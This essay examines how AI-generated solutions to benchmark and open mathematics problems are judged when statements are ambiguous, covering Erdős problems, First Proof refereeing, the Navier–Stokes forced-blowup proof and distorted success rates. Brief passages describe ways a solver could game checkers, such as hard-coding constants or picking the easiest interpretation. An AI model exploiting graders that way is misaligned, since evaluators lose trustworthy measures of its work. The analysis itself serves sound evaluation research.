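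Whoever writes the checking program has to put every unstated convention into code. Suppose a program tests solutions of the Erdős–Straus equation for n = 5 by checking whether 1/x + 1/y + 1/z equals 4/5. Unless it also checks that x, y and z are positive, it will accept 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/5. Some problems in HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, ask for an exact formula for a constant, and the program compares the formula's value with a very precise numerical one. Without a further check, a solver could pass by typing in the digits. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject hard-coded constants and numerical methods, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*.

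Programs can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two of its open problems because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". A false negative is particularly hard to notice on an open problem because there is no known answer to check the grader against.

Such programs cannot grade some correct answers. A counterexample to the Erdős–Straus conjecture would be a single number n, and a finite search could confirm it. But if the conjecture is true, the task "find a counterexample" has no solution, and a proof that none exists would receive no credit. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems are unsolvable in the form the benchmark requires.

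### Referees and disputed readings in First Proof

Referees who read a proof have to agree on what the question was. The First Proof organizers did not grade their first round, in February 2026, so Google DeepMind asked mathematicians to assess the solutions by its agent Aletheia. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain why the experts marked one of Aletheia's two solutions to Problem 5 as "Misinterpreted".

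Problem 5 asked the solver to define a version of the "slice filtration", a tool from algebraic topology, and then to state and prove a theorem about it. The experts acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. One version of the agent used an archaic meaning of the term, and the reviewers stopped there without checking the proof, so it may or may not be technically correct. Checking it would not change whether the agent solved the intended problem, but it would show whether the agent made a mathematical mistake or only chose an outdated definition.

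Five of seven experts rated the solution to Problem 8 correct. The seven largely agreed about the mathematics, including that some steps were sketchy. They split because each understood the required standard, "publishable after minor revisions", differently. Feng and colleagues went by the majority and counted the problem as solved. *RMA* (2026), which evaluates another agent on the same ten problems, uses a stricter rule. At least three experts judge each solution, and any disagreement makes the verdict inconclusive, as it would for Problem 8.

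For the second round, the organizers tried to define the grading standard precisely. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe how 30 referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. The referees chose between "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". To separate minor from major revisions, they asked themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to make the correction without review.

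The referees were lenient about gaps in a solution's wording. A solution to Problem 7 relied on the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees assumed that it meant a condition from the problem statement, found the proof correct on that basis, and asked for minor revisions. But they rejected a solution to Problem 4 because it proved a weaker theorem than the one posed.

Problem 3 was unusual because a full answer to it, as worded, required more than its authors could prove. It concerns weights that add up to 1, each counted independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the counted weights add up to at least p with probability at least p. The authors had proved this only for p up to $10^{-46}$. They suspect that it holds up to 1/3, but think that proving that could be as hard as settling a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

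Two of the systems claimed the full answer, but the referees rejected both because key lemmas were false or unsupported. Another system proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6, and gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It did not settle the question either, but all three referees recommended minor revisions. They could do this because they knew what the authors had hoped for. On Problem 4, which asked for a proof of a definite statement, referees rejected an openly partial solution even though its progress was new.

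AI systems can do part of this work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) first checks scope alone: "is the thing proved the thing asked?" The check fails a proof that adds a hypothesis, covers only some cases or reaches a weaker conclusion, so it would have caught the weaker theorem on Problem 4. But like any check against the wording alone, it would pass a trivial solution.

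A strict checker can also reject proofs for relying on assumptions that every specialist makes. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested one on 21 First Proof solutions that experts had already judged. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs, two of which a simpler checker had accepted, but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. Problem 7 of the first round concerns certain subgroups of a "real semi-simple Lie group". Specialists assume that these groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't require this, so the checker did not add the assumption, and the proof doesn't hold without it.

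### What to do with an answer that fits only the words

When a model appears to fail a question, graders should first find the source of the error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into errors by the model, by the grader and in the benchmark itself. If only the grader or the answer key is wrong, it is enough to correct it and regrade the stored answers. A faulty question is harder to fix because the stored answers respond to the uncorrected version.

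Sometimes the grader can accept the answer to every fair reading. The answer key for $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ would list 2, 4 and 12, and the key for the physics question would list both numbers of cycles. This takes little work and needs no new answers, though a longer list makes guessing easier. It works only if the readings are about equally hard. For x/(y+z) + y/(z+x) + z/(x+y) = 4, accepting (11, 4, −1) as well as the 80-digit solution would make a hard problem easy.

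Giving credit for a stated interpretation is fairer, but the grader has to read the whole response. A model could also choose the easiest interpretation, so the interpretation has to be one that a specialist would consider reasonable. A response that gives 2, 4 and 12, with the condition for each, should get full credit because it contains the intended answer and identifies what the question left unstated.

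A benchmark should also decide in advance how much credit to give for reporting that a question is faulty. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how people and models grade university-level proofs, includes a problem that asked for a proof of a partly false theorem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 "proved" it and scored 0. GPT-5 Pro recognized that the statement was false, then "proved" another false claim, and scored 0.25. The graders evidently thought that noticing the fault deserved some credit.

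Correcting the question and rerunning the models gives the clearest result but costs the most. In January, Epoch AI found the two faulty Tier 4 problems. One had a grader fault, so Epoch re-marked the stored answers and found that five model configurations had solved it. The other was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the whole tier, and two of them solved it. The cutoff saved money, but the weaker models' results still come from the faulty wording. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar correction outside a benchmark. The statement on Bloom's website was vague, so forum users counted the first AI solution as partial and agreed on what the problem should be. Kevin Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version.

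Dropping the question is the last resort, for cases where nobody can establish what the author meant. Its main cost is that ambiguous questions are not spread evenly. In Humanity's Last Exam, auditors could not settle the validity of most of the flagged statements in physics, engineering and the humanities, whereas in mathematics they almost always could. Dropping every doubtful question would therefore tilt the exam toward mathematics. (The effect of all these corrections on the scores is a separate calculation.)

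### Does the literal answer deserve credit?

One view is that the literal answer is right. The model had only the wording to work from, and the author could have added a word to make the assumption explicit. The models that answered PLD1 correctly as worded made no mathematical error, and marking them wrong penalizes careful reading. An answer key that accepts only the intended answer may also favor models that remember the original problem over models that reason well.

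The counterargument is that working out what a question means is part of mathematics. Specialists routinely leave out conditions, as with the linear groups in First Proof's Problem 7, and a research assistant who needed every condition spelled out would be of limited use. A student who proved the three-line version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture and announced that the conjecture was solved would have shown poor judgment, even if the algebra was correct.

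Both sides could accept that a solver is responsible only for what it could have inferred, but published rules differ on what that includes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* treats a missing assumption as the benchmark's fault if the intended answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem statement. Zhai and colleagues also let a problem rely on conventions that are standard in the field. Problem 7 could be faulty under the physics rule and sound under theirs, because its statement omits the assumption that the groups are linear, which specialists all know.

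The broader rule suits a benchmark meant to measure research ability, provided the convention is standard. The experts themselves called Problem 5 ambiguous, which suggests that its convention was not standard and that "misinterpreted" should not count as a mathematical failure there. The narrower rule is fairer for questions aimed at a general solver.

Under either rule, the solver needs some clue to infer the intended meaning. If a problem is labelled the Erdős–Straus conjecture but specifies only "integers", the name and the three-line solution both suggest that a word is missing, so it is reasonable to expect a strong solver to notice. The question about $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ in whole numbers contains no such clue. All three readings are equally easy and natural, so a model that gives the author's answer does so by luck.

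A benchmark can test separately whether a model supplies unstated assumptions by posing each problem twice, once with every condition stated and once with a standard condition left out. The score on the complete version shows whether the model can do the mathematics, and the drop in score on the incomplete version shows how often it fails to supply the missing condition.

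## Judging whether an open problem has been solved as intended

An announced solution to an open problem has no answer key to be checked against and often has not been refereed, so readers have to work out which question it answers. On 30 November 2025, word spread that an AI system had solved Erdős's Problem 124. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked for two checks "before everyone goes crazy". He wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement matched Erdős's question, and someone to check that the literature did not already contain a solution.

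The literature search shows whether a solution is new. It can change the picture a lot: in the study by Feng and colleagues, the number of apparently new solutions was once nine and ended at five. Finding out whether a solution answers the intended question takes other steps:

1. Find the exact statement that the proof establishes. It is in the theorem or the Lean file, and headlines and abstracts often leave out conditions.
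2. Trace the question to the papers in which its author posed it. A website or a Lean collection is only a copy.
3. List the versions the author asked, with dates, and work out whether a proof of one would settle another.
4. Look for a trivial solution to the version that the proof settles. If there is one, check whether the announced proof does anything more.
5. Ask a specialist which version people in the field have been trying to solve.
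6. Report which version the proof settles and which versions it leaves open.

### Problem 124: an easy version and a hard one

Problem 124 starts from different integers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, each at least 3, with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \geq 1.$$

The integers 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of a base at most once. Erdős's papers contain two versions, which differ in the powers they allow:

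- In two problem collections from 1997, each base d supplies all its powers, starting with $d^0 = 1$.
- In a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, each base supplies only the powers from $d^k$ on, and the claim has to hold for every k ≥ 1. The bases must also have no common factor above 1, since such a factor would divide every sum.

The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, on the Lean statement in Google DeepMind's collection. Aristotle proved the 1997 version. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof did not rely on it.

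The 1997 version has a short proof. List the powers of all the bases together in increasing order, with 1 appearing once for each base. The sums skip no integer if each number x in the list is at most 1 more than the total of the numbers before it. For each base d, let q be the smallest power of d that does not come before x, so q ≥ x. The powers of d below q add up to (q − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So every x in the list meets the condition, and every positive integer is a sum of the required kind.

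The argument fails if the powers start at $d^k$. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, it guarantees only that the numbers before x add up to at least x − 4, but the sum must be at least x − 1. Some integers are missing. For example, 15 is not a sum of different numbers from 3, 4, 7 and 9, although it equals 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 when the extra 1s are allowed. The 1996 question is whether there are always only finitely many such exceptions.

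In the thread that Nguyễn had started, Bloom called the proof a correct solution of a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. But he said that this was the easier of two versions, and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He thought the easier version was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem, and would not have been surprised to learn that it had been set in a competition. He gave little weight to the 30 years for which the problem had supposedly been open, since he doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. He had not tried it himself before putting it on his website. Alexeev similarly concluded on the website's forum that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem, but not "the" version.

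It is unclear whether Erdős meant to ask the easy version. Bloom speculated that Erdős meant the hard version and miswrote it in the 1997 collections, which came out after his death. But the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős could have meant to ask the easy version without realizing it was easy. Either way, an accurate report would say that Aristotle proved the 1997 version and left the 1996 version open.

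### Problem 728: a repair that needs two conditions

Problem 728 comes from a paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus. The problem is how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a, b and n are positive integers and a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. In a related problem, where a!b! must divide n! alone, Erdős had proved that the gap is at most a constant multiple of log n. The question on Bloom's website was therefore whether k can be larger than C log n for infinitely many n, with a and b both at least εn.

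Setting a = n answers that question immediately. The gap k then equals b, so a!b! and n!(a + b − n)! both equal n!b!, and the divisibility holds for every b. With b = n, the gap is as large as n.

The repaired version also limits a + b from above, so that k has to lie between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2 \log n$. This rules out the trivial solution a = n for large n, because k would equal b, which is at least εn, and εn eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The constant ε has to be small, because otherwise no a and b would meet the conditions for large n. If a and b were both at least 0.6n, for instance, their sum would be at least 1.2n, which is more than $n + C_2 \log n$ once n is large.

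The upper limit on k rules out the trivial solution a = n only if b must also be at least εn. If b can be small, a = n is a solution with b any integer between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2 \log n$. The main theorem of *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* includes only the divisibility and the two limits on k, so taken literally it has a one-line proof. The paper does explain that its construction satisfies a much stronger condition, with a and b both very close to n/2, and that the theorem records only the size of k. Someone who checked the theorem but not the construction could wrongly conclude that the AI had found only the trivial solution.

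The construction came from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, which Kevin Barreto operated, and the final result was a Lean proof. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. With m = 3 and k = 2, for example, 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. In general, the divisibility holds exactly when

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \text{ divides } \binom{2m}{m}.$$

Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, when m = 3, the binary sum 11 + 11 has two carries, and $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

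A digit of at least p/2 always causes a carry. The lower digits of a typical m behave much like random digits, so many of them are at least p/2, and there are usually more than enough carries. The divisibility can fail only if m has unusually few large digits, or if one of the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M for which either happens for some prime p up to 2k, and shows that other values remain when M is large. The divisibility never fails for larger primes, so a suitable m exists for every choice of $C_1 < C_2$.

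This settles the repaired question, but not the open-ended one of how large k can be. Terence Tao observed that the same argument allows gaps up to $\exp(c\sqrt{\log n})$ for some small constant c, far more than any multiple of log n, but this does not show where the limit lies. The argument is also close to earlier human work. Barreto, who co-wrote the study by Feng and colleagues, stresses there that it appears to be inspired by Carl Pomerance.

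### Problem 75: a slip in Erdős's own paper

A trivial solution is easy to recognize once someone has found it, but the faulty wording of Problem 75 led to nontrivial mathematics.

The problem is about infinite graphs. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The stronger form of the problem on Bloom's website was to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any n vertices include an independent set of at least cn vertices, for some fixed c > 0. So the whole graph needs uncountably many colors, but every finite piece has a large part that needs only one.

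Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent, found such a graph with c = 1/4. Its vertices are the pairs (x, y) of elements of an ordered set D with x < y, and edges join each pair (x, y) to the pairs (y, z). Given any n vertices, we can toss a coin for every element of D that occurs in them and keep the pairs (x, y) for which x came up heads and y tails. No edge joins two of the kept pairs, since the element they shared would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least n/4 pairs.

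For the whole graph to need ℵ₁ colors, D has to be very large, which gives the graph more than ℵ₁ vertices. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues learned that the intended question was about graphs with exactly ℵ₁ vertices. The website had accurately reproduced a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself left out the condition.

The solution fails once the condition is added. Any ℵ₁ vertices of Aletheia's graph involve at most ℵ₁ elements of D, and a lemma in the solution implies that ℵ₀ colors are then enough to color them. So no subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices can be used to answer the intended question.

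Looking for a short solution would not have exposed this error, because the faulty version isn't trivial. Aletheia's proof contained an invalid step, which Feng and colleagues repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis (that no infinite size lies between those of the integers and the real numbers). A Lean proof would not have helped either, since the fault was in the question. The best clue was a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, in which Feng and colleagues found essentially the same solution. Erdős is unlikely to have posed in 1995 a question he had helped to answer 13 years earlier.

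### Problem 741: three meanings of "density"

Sometimes the original papers do not settle the matter, because the author used a word with several accepted meanings. The first part of Problem 741 concerns a set A of positive integers for which A + A, the set of all sums of two elements of A, has positive density. The question is whether one can always split A into two parts, B and C, so that B + B and C + C both have positive density.

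The density of a set is, roughly, the share of all positive integers that belong to it. More precisely, it is the value that the share among the integers up to N approaches as N grows. The share may not approach any value. For the integers whose first digit is 1, it keeps moving between about 1/9 (at N = 999, for example) and 5/9 (at N = 1,999), so that set has a lower density of 1/9, an upper density of 5/9 and no exact density.

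A Google DeepMind agent that writes Lean proofs worked on the problem, and *FrontierMath Erdős* gives the outcome for each meaning:

| Meaning of "positive density" | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Exact: the share tends to a positive limit | The agent disproved the claim |
| Upper: the share keeps returning above some fixed positive number | The agent proved the claim |
| Lower: the share eventually stays above some fixed positive number | Open |

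These outcomes are consistent because changing the meaning changes both what one may assume about A + A and what one has to show about the two parts. An answer for one meaning therefore does not carry over to the others. A specialist would also want to know why the claim fails for exact density. It could fail merely because the share for B + B or C + C never converges, in which case we would learn little about how large those sets are.

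Bloom's website now marks Problem 741 as solved. That is defensible, since the agent dealt with two natural readings, but the label doesn't show that a third reading is still open. The same agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and a variant of Problem 138 that Erdős had also posed, but the website still lists both problems as open. These labels depend on an editor's judgment about which version matters most.

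Solving a different version of a problem can also prove more than solving the original would. For Problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker claim that Gérald Tenenbaum had proposed. Erdős's claim implies Tenenbaum's, so the agent had also disproved Erdős's claim and fully solved the original problem. The list of versions should therefore show which ones imply which.

### The Navier–Stokes equations with an external force

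The most prominent dispute over which question an AI had answered concerns a problem with a carefully written official statement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and the pressure p of a fluid change over time:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity and f is an external force, such as gravity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official statement, asks for a proof of any one of four claims:

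| Claim | In all of space | In a flow that repeats in space |
|---|---|---|
| Without any force, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever | C | D |

A and C would both be true if smooth flows never broke down by themselves but a suitable force could make one break down. A proof of C would therefore count as a solution under the official rules but leave A undecided.

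On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by an internal model. The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every viscosity, some smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded. The paper concludes that this establishes C and D. *Formal Conjectures* says that the accompanying Lean proof uses the statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes such as notation, so OpenAI did not write a statement to fit its proof.

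The force is easy to miss. Neither the paper's abstract nor the opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mentions it. A specialist could infer it from the abstract's remark that the flow "starts from rest", because a fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it. Other readers have to check the theorem. They also need the official problem statement, since press accounts can get it wrong. The Free Press Journal correctly reported that the proof involved a force, but wrongly said that the prize specified the version without one.

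Allowing a force would make the problem trivial if the force could be anything. One could choose any flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the force. The official statement prevents this by requiring the force to be smooth and to die away quickly at large distances and times. The difficulty in OpenAI's proof, which takes more than 150 pages, is finding a flow in which the individual terms become infinite but cancel so well that the leftover force stays smooth. The solution is therefore not trivial, but it does use a freedom that A and B do not give: the solver can choose the flow first and work out the force afterwards.

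### What specialists and the Clay Institute said

Specialists broadly agree about what OpenAI proved but not about how much it matters. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett's article in Scientific American, quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers the Clay problem settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Luis Martínez-Zoroa confirmed that most other groups had been working on the case without a force. Diego Córdoba defended including a force, arguing that every known fluid is under some external force.

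On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup disappears if the force is removed, and that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case. This is strong evidence that the forced and unforced versions are different problems. Until then, people could still hope that the forced version was a step toward the unforced one.

The history casts doubt on Howlett's further claim that the language model in a sense found and exploited a loophole. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent the previous few years developing a method for building such a force, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that they and Fan Zheng had suggested. These mathematicians knew exactly what the field wanted and had chosen the same approach to the official problem statement, so the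 model did not misunderstand its prompt.

Fefferman included the force in alternatives C and D on purpose, so the route did not depend on an oversight. He wrote that the four alternatives were meant "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", though one can argue that C and D fail to retain it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet announced a decision or said whether the force matters. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation as deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) refers more cautiously to "claims" that the problem has been settled, and says that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Neither statement mentions the force. The wording of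 C makes it hard to see how the institute could reject the proof for answering the wrong question.

The unforced version may not stay open for long. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper arguing that a flow can break down with no force. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released the numerical calculation on which the proof depends. If the proof holds up, it will settle both questions in all of space. It would disprove A and also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth and C allows it.

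For now, an accurate report would include both that OpenAI's proof establishes C and D of the official statement and that it does not decide what happens without a force. "AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem" is true of the prize problem as written but misleading about the question most specialists were working on.

### Why the origin of the mismatch matters

These mismatches arose in different ways, and the origin affects both who can resolve the question and how much credit the solution deserves.

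A copying error is the simplest to deal with, because checking the original source settles it. The website's version of Problem 128 omitted the word "induced", which Erdős had included in his 1993 paper. A solution that works only because the word is missing does not solve the problem Erdős posed, and the editor just has to restore the word.

An author's mistake, as in Problem 75, is harder to confirm. The cited paper contains the same faulty wording, so comparing the copy with it shows no discrepancy. Confirming the mistake requires the author's other papers or a specialist who knows the subject's history. The solution may still be a worthwhile theorem, but it does not settle the intended problem. Aletheia's solution would have been worthwhile if the 1982 paper had not already contained nearly the same result.

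Problem 124 and Problem 741 may not have a single intended reading. Erdős published both versions of Problem 124, and nobody can now ask him what he meant by "density" in Problem 741. A solution to one version answers a question he plausibly meant to ask, so it would be unfair to dismiss it as a misreading, but it does not solve the whole problem.

In the Navier–Stokes case, the literal reading of the official statement matches the author's intention but differs from what most interests the field. The author's text should decide who gets the prize. Specialists should judge what is still worth working on, and their view that the unforced case matters more does not diminish the proof of C.

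The categories overlap. If Bloom's speculation is right, the easy version of Problem 124 was also a slip. Problem 124 would then be the same kind of case as Problem 75, except that its faulty version was easy.

### Changing the question after someone has solved it

When a solution exposes a faulty statement, the usual response is to correct the statement and keep the problem open. In the thread about Problem 124, Joseph Myers described this as reformulating a problem to keep the intended idea while eliminating the easy argument. Most of the corrections described above are of this kind, and they are useful because without them a list of open problems would fill up with uninformative solutions.

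The practice could also make it impossible for any model to succeed. Someone who doubts that AI can do research mathematics could find a reason to reword every problem that it solves, and each solution would then count as an answer to a badly stated question. This can happen even when an editor acts in good faith, because people examine a statement far more critically after a machine has solved it and will find flaws they would otherwise have overlooked.

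Evidence of what a problem intended is most reliable when it predates the solution. The hard version of Problem 124 was in print in 1996, almost 30 years before Aristotle solved the easy one, so nobody could have invented it to deny Aristotle credit. Alexeev, who had more reason than most to object, accepted that the 1996 version was still open and thought it reasonable to keep the problem open by changing the statement. The "at most" missing from Problem 918 is similarly reliable evidence, because Erdős and Hajnal had written it in 1968.

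Problem 728 had weaker support of this kind, since forum users had to work out a sensible version between the first AI solution and the final one. But revising a problem need not prevent a solver from succeeding. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle went on to prove the repaired version. The new conditions would also have been just as necessary if a person had solved the problem first, because they exclude a family of solutions that would make the question pointless.

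A revision would be suspicious if it excluded the announced solution and little else, had no support in the author's papers or in earlier partial results, and came from someone who had been content with the old wording. Dropping C and D from the Navier–Stokes prize now would come close to this, because the official statement had allowed a force for 26 years and researchers had openly pursued that route. The institute could still pose the unforced case as a new problem.

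The official statement contains a legitimate correction. An erratum to Fefferman adds that in the repeating version, the pressure must repeat in space, as the velocity does. Without that condition, a pressure that falls steadily in one direction could push all of the fluid equally and set a fluid at rest moving with no external force. Nobody who understands the problem would want to allow this, and the correction doesn't single out anyone's solution.

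An editor revising a problem can also err in the solver's favor, for example by settling on the reading that a model happened to solve. The label on Problem 741 shows that problems on Bloom's website are not always given the reading that keeps them open. But the same person words the problems there and decides which ones count as solved, so it helps if others can see what changed and when.

The simplest way to make a change visible is to leave the old statement in place. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers of Google DeepMind's collection never alter a published benchmark release. If a proof exposes a misformalization, they correct the statement in the next release, so anyone can still see what a prover was asked to prove and what it proved. For Problem 124, Alexeev similarly suggested adding the other version as a separate problem and linking the two, instead of rewording the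 entry. That would keep the solution with the version it solves and leave the harder version listed as open.

Statements that people wrote and reviewed before a solution existed are the most convincing. Besides the Navier–Stokes statement, the Google DeepMind collection already had one for the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (a consistent way of using complex numbers as coordinates). Alpöge announced in 2026 that it does, and a Lean proof of that earlier statement confirmed the result. If a problem has no such statement, an announcement about it should at least quote the wording the solver received, with its date and source, so that later corrections cannot obscure what the solver achieved.

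## Estimating how far a success rate is distorted

A few misread questions may barely change a success rate or may account for most of it, depending mainly on how hard the other questions are. The best-documented case is the December 2025 run of Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on Bloom's collection.

### One run, several success rates

Between 2 and 9 December, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in verifier kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders marked 12 of these as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 were meaningfully correct.

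The answers were graded in two rounds. First, mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields graded them quickly, accepting that some of their judgments would be unreliable, and left 27 candidates for a small group of specialists. Since 63 answers were technically correct, the first round must have eliminated at least 36 of those, presumably because the misreading was obvious. The cases that took the most work to judge were among the remaining 27, about half of which the specialists rejected.

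These counts support at least three success rates:

| Rate | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 31.5% | 63 of 200 | How often an answer that the verifier approved is technically correct |
| 6.5% | 13 of 200 | How often such an answer solves the intended problem |
| 1.9% | 13 of 700 | How often a problem on the list ends up with a meaningfully correct answer |

All three figures are accurate. Someone deciding whether to trust an approved answer needs the 6.5%, and someone deciding whether to run the agent on a similar list needs the 1.9%. The 31.5% measures how often the mathematics is valid, and announcing only this figure would make the agent look 17 times as productive as it was.

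Even 13 out of 700 is "not a proof-success rate", as *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out. The 13 include solutions that the agent looked up, and the 700 include problems that were open only according to the website. For five of the 13, Aletheia found a published solution. For three more, it produced its own solution and human auditors then found an earlier one. (The answer to Problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem.)

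That leaves five apparently new solutions, three of which answer only one part of a problem. Since at least eight of the 700 problems were not really open, the rate on open problems was five out of at most 692, or 0.7%. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. At least one of the five is well supported, because the system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) has since written a complete Lean proof of the theorem that answers Problem 1051.

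The rates could also be too low, because the human graders saw only answers the verifier had kept, and some of the 488 it rejected may have been correct. Grading a random sample of the rejected answers would help show how many were, but the sample would have to be large. If graders read 50 and found none correct, there could still be more than 20 correct answers among the other 438.

### Why hard problems magnify loopholes

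In this run, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions, or 79%, did not solve the intended problem. A fairly small share of badly worded problems can produce such a figure when the others are very hard, so it does not mean that 79% of the problems were badly worded.

Suppose that a share f of the statements has an easy unintended reading, and that the model solves each of these, in the unintended sense, with probability q. It solves each of the other statements as intended with probability p. Out of N statements, the model will on average return fqN correct solutions that miss the point and (1 − f)pN that do not. The share of correct solutions that miss the point is therefore

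$$\frac{fq}{fq + (1-f)p}.$$

With f = 0.08, q = 0.9 and p = 0.02, the share of solutions that miss the point is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.0184), or about 80%. For 700 problems, that would be about 50 solutions that miss the point and 13 that don't, which is what the graders found.

It is easier to see what drives the result by dividing the misses by the hits:

$$\frac{\text{solutions that miss the point}}{\text{solutions that do not}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{q}{p}.$$

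Here there are only 0.087 faulty statements for each sound one, but the model is 45 times as likely to solve a faulty statement as a sound one. It therefore solves almost four faulty statements for every sound one. For the same reason, most positive results are false when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

With the same faulty statements and a stronger model, or easier problems, the share falls quickly:

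| Chance of solving a sound statement (p) | Share of correct solutions that miss the point |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 14% |

So the 79% from December 2025 can't be assumed to hold for other systems. A better model working through the same list would have a lower share of misses. But people tend to give better models harder problems, which lowers p again.

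The values of f, q and p are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for these problems, and other values fit just as well. The predicted counts would be practically the same if twice as many statements had loopholes and the agent found them half as often (f = 0.16, q = 0.45, p = 0.022), or with f = 0.4, q = 0.18 and p = 0.031. However, f must be at least 7%, because 50 different problems received an answer that missed the point.

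Aletheia was given the problems without the definitions on Bloom's website, so f should not be taken as the site's error rate. Adding the definitions to the prompt should lower f, but that alone might not be enough. If f were halved to 0.04 in the first example, 65% of the correct solutions would still not solve the intended problem.

The formula also ignores the chance that a model solves a faulty statement in the intended sense. When a verifier filters the answers, q and p must include the chance that an answer passes the filter. A three-line proof of an easy reading is simpler to verify than a long proof of a hard one, so the filter may have raised the share of misses.

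### Correcting a benchmark score

When people have audited a benchmark's statements, we can correct a score directly. *Formal Conjectures* reports such an audit for a fixed set of 100 Lean statements with known solutions. Half are solved research problems, and the rest are test lemmas, basic facts about definitions and textbook exercises. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean had the best result, proving 68 of the statements.

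The audit found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven differ slightly from their source but are valid problems of at least the same difficulty, so they can stay. Four are unprovable as written, and three are weaker than intended. Dropping the unprovable and weaker statements leaves 93.

The model cannot have proved any of the four unprovable statements, but its 68 proofs may include any number of the three weakened ones. Between 65 and 68 proofs therefore still count, and the corrected score is between 65/93 and 68/93, or 70% to 73%. The faulty wording had made the model look slightly worse than it was, because the unprovable statements lowered its score more than the weakened ones could have raised it.

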